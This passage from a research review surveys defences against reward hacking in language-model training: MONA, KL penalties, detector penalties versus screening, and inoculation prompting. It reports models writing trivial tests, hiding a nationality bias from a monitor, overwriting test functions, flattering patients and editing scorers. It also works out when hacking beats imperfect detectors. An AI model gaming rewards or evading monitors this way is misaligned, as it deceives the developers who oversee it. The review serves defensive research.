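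Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests, such as sets in which every test had the same correct output. With MONA, which used the same feedback, it earned less of the measured reward but solved more problems when the researchers applied their own tests. The researchers had told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve, and they note that this instruction may have affected what it explored.

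In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way never mentioned nationality, but it wrote more favourable summaries for some nationalities than for others and decided accordingly. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without knowing the nationality, and the swap made little difference.

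The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the loan decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden use of nationality returned. The overseer therefore has to predict whether a step will help, and the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to expert players. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring.

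MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. If developers treat a whole response as one step, MONA also does not stop the model from padding it. Smaller steps help with this, but the overseer has to judge more of them.

MONA and the stop-gradient for forecasts both remove credit for effects on the world, but MONA replaces some of the lost foresight with the overseer's.

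### How much does a KL penalty hold back?

If developers can't protect the training signal, they can limit how much it changes the model. Under the KL-penalty formula used for majority votes, training multiplies the odds of a shortcut by e^(1/β) if its reward is 1 higher than the alternative's. The table shows how likely a shortcut becomes if it starts at one in a million.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final odds of the shortcut |
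|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 485 to 1 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the share of responses that take the shortcut from about one in 45 to nearly all. At β = 0.072, half of responses do. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another.

The penalty holds back good new ideas as well as shortcuts. At β = 0.1, an honest method that starts with a probability of one in a million also stops at about 2%. The penalty is therefore most useful when the hack is very rare and the honest solution is not.

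Many hacks aren't rare enough for a KL penalty to prevent them. In the benchmark *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses before training. With an advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of hacking. This is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but later results fit it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), every run on the standard problems without a detector learned to hack despite a KL penalty.

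### Stopping early and combining rewards

Early stopping limits reward hacking by ending training before a hack becomes dominant. In *Steering RL Training*, hacks usually became dominant after 80 to 100 updates. A developer who stopped at 80 would avoid most of the hacking but lose any real improvement that would have followed. As with majority-vote rewards, choosing when to stop requires some checks against ground truth.

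*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training begins, when hacking will take off. It uses data from 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, with 33 training recipes. How often a model hacked at the beginning was not enough to predict when hacking would take off, because this also depended on the recipe and on chance. The researchers used a simulator built from these runs to choose the order of the problems and identify risky prompts, which delayed hacking by 96.6% and improved performance. With that delay, hacking that would have taken off at update 90 would do so at about update 177.

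Easier problems also reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues found that, without a detector, hacking appeared in 60% of runs on their easiest set of problems and 100% on their hardest, and that it started about 70 updates later on the easiest set. Continuing the easy runs from 400 to 800 updates made little difference, so the easier problems may have prevented some hacking as well as delaying it. They recommend a gradual curriculum as an alternative, but they tested only easier mixtures, and *SimHack* found that moving from easy to hard problems made hacking worse. Until someone resolves this, including easy problems throughout training seems safer.

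Developers can also add several rewards together, in the hope that a hack of one will lose points on another. This works only if the loss is larger than the gain. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write short biographies, with rewards for detail, accuracy and overall quality. It learned to include many more facts, a lot of them false, because the gain in detail outweighed the loss in accuracy. A developer could prevent this trade by giving no reward to biographies below a minimum level of accuracy, but the result would still depend on how well the program that scores accuracy detects false claims.

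A minor reward can also matter more than it appears to. In a medical task, Wong and colleagues gave 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggestion. The suggestions were right half the time, so always agreeing with the patient earned

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75

The model learned to agree with patients, although correct answers would have received a higher reward. But if a model's own mistakes rarely match the patient's suggestion, the 0.5 makes agreeing a better strategy than ignoring the suggestion until the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

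### Penalise the hack or discard it?

*Steering RL Training* compares defences against one flaw. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, and the prompt named the function that would test its code. The model could replace that function by defining its own with the same name. After training without a defence, it hacked on 79% of evaluation problems. On another 14%, it replaced the function even though its answer was correct.

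When a detector flags a response, developers can penalise it or screen it out. A penalty subtracts points, so training makes the response less likely. Screening leaves the response out of the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

With a perfect detector, penalties and screening both worked, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. Hacking stayed near zero with penalties and reached 0.9% with screening. The small rise probably came from correct answers that also replaced the test function. Screening kept these answers, so training continued to reward replacing the function.

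The researchers then simulated worse detectors by flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels. Penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening, with hacking exceeding 20% in one penalty run and four screening runs. But penalties also reduced coding ability more, because training punished honest solutions too. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The comparison is rough because each condition had only three runs.

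The benchmark's scoring shows why a penalty can be too small. A response earned 0.5 for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests, and the penalty was also 3. If the detector catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This average is higher than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer, and in one run hacking took over in this way. A penalty of 4 would have reduced the average to −0.1.

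Honest attempts sometimes succeed, so the full comparison depends on how hard the problem is. Let c be the detector's accuracy, P the penalty and s the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. If the detector's errors are random, the average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − cP

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − (1 − c)P

Hacking therefore pays if s is below 1 − (2c − 1)P/3. The table gives this threshold for several detectors.

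| Detector accuracy | Hacking pays if s is below (P = 3) | Hacking pays if s is below (P = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | never | never |
| 90% | 20% | never |
| 70% | 60% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so hacking can get a higher reward than honesty on the hard problems even if honesty does better on average. This also helps explain why easier problems reduced hacking. But the table shows only the incentive to hack, and the model stayed honest in many runs with poor detectors, probably because training never reinforced enough of the early hacks.

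Wong and colleagues repeated the tests with ten runs per condition and found that simulated detectors with random errors matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. A real detector's errors follow patterns, and training can favour whatever the detector tends to miss. The real detectors were judge models and probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. In the earlier benchmark, probes combined with penalties had stopped hacking completely, but in the later study most runs with such penalties still learned to hack.

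The training data for the probes may explain the difference. The earlier probe learned from examples of the hack it had to detect, while the later ones had to generalise from other datasets. Wong and colleagues got much better results when they trained a probe on hacks from the same environment, but developers can only do this if they have already seen the hack.

They now advise screening with probes, using stronger models as judges, and setting a sensitive threshold that misses fewer hacks but flags more honest responses. In one setting, a very strong penalty, with double the weight, caused 40% of runs to deteriorate until the model gave almost only wrong answers. With their recommended changes, a judge removed the excess flattery in the medical task without reducing performance and fully suppressed false claims in the biographies. The best probe reduced those false claims by only nine percentage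 points.

Hacks are easier to detect when they leave a trace. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating requires editing a file, so a program can detect it by comparing the files before and after. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a detected hack by 25%, 50% or 75%. Hacking fell below 20%, and the model kept improving at the real task. Prompts that forbade tampering also suppressed hacking, but the stricter prompt reduced true performance to zero.

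Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked best. Only about 1.2% of the solutions that the model first learned from contained a hack. With those solutions removed, the model almost never hacked, and it solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any other condition. A developer has to check the initial solutions only once, but the method can't help if a model discovers the hack during reinforcement learning, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did.

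### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting uses a training prompt that allows the model to cheat, or even asks it to. Developers remove this instruction after training. They hope the model will learn to cheat when told to, rather than in general. Permission might also stop reward hacking from leading to other misconduct, because a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, and so is less likely to take on the character of a cheat.

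The evidence is stronger for preventing other misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises Anthropic's November 2025 study, in which models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned. Changing the prompt in this way was the most reliable remedy Anthropic tested.

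Jose and Stastny reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models learned to hack with or without inoculation, but the inoculated ones scored about the same on misconduct tests as models that had never hacked. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their replication, but their models showed little misconduct on most tests to begin with, so a benefit would have been harder to detect.

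The permission seems to work only as part of the prompt. Jose and Stastny also trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The models' answers to questions reflected this view, but after learning to hack they were more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without seeing the documents.

Results for reducing the hacking itself are less consistent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen 2 7B entirely on examples of reward hacking. With inoculation, the model hacked less and solved more problems than without it, and two of the four prompts left it better than before training. But in *Steering RL Training*, some inoculated runs ended with little hacking and others hacked almost every time. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly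 eliminated hacking once the instruction was removed, but it reduced true performance early in training, and the model only partly recovered.

One likely reason is that fine-tuning uses fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the prompt also changes what the model writes. When the prompt permits cheating, the model cheats more, so it gets less practice at honest solutions. The Anthropic study measured misconduct other than hacking, while *Steering RL Training* measured hacking after training, so their results don't contradict each other.

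After inoculation, a user can also still trigger the bad behaviour by typing an instruction similar to the one used in training. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, note that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They fine-tuned models on reckless advice about topics such as extreme sports. An inoculated Qwen model trained on the sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 32% of the time when a user typed the original instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind such triggers.

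Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token, which they deleted before deployment so that users could not type it. The rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. The method also worked on examples of reward hacking but failed on flattery and harassment. It hides the reckless behaviour rather than removing it, since an attacker with access to the weights could bring much of it back in Gemma and some of it in OLMo.

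### Which defence suits which failure?

The right defence depends on how the model gets its unearned score.

| Failure | First defence | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Padded text | Reward a correct answer and leave confidence out of the score | Tasks with no known answer |
| Inflated grades | Use an outside grade as the reward | Errors by the outside grader |
| Edited scorers | Run a stored copy of the tests where the model can't reach it | Code written only for those tests |

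Padding is a problem with the reward formula, so protecting the code that computes the reward doesn't help. Decoupled approval doesn't help either, because the padding is part of the answer being graded. If a developer has to use a confidence reward, small sets of questions and early stopping are better options, and updating the scorer may delay the padding. A KL penalty should slow padding most when the model rarely pads its answers to begin with.

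In Africa and Ting's experiment, separating the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation but did not end it. A separate judge makes its own errors, and the best remedy depends on the kind of error. A judge that solves the problem first can catch convincing wrong answers, and occasional checks against ground truth reduce what a model gains from persuasive wording. If the answer contains instructions to the judge, the developer needs a checker that doesn't follow instructions in the text it grades.

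Scorer editing is the easiest of the three to prevent with ordinary engineering, because making files read-only and running the scorer outside the container remove most opportunities. Developers can catch many of the remaining attempts by comparing files, and can then discourage them with a penalty. Decoupled approval and MONA become more useful when the model can reach the scorer through a long series of individually harmless steps, because developers may not know which files or services to lock.
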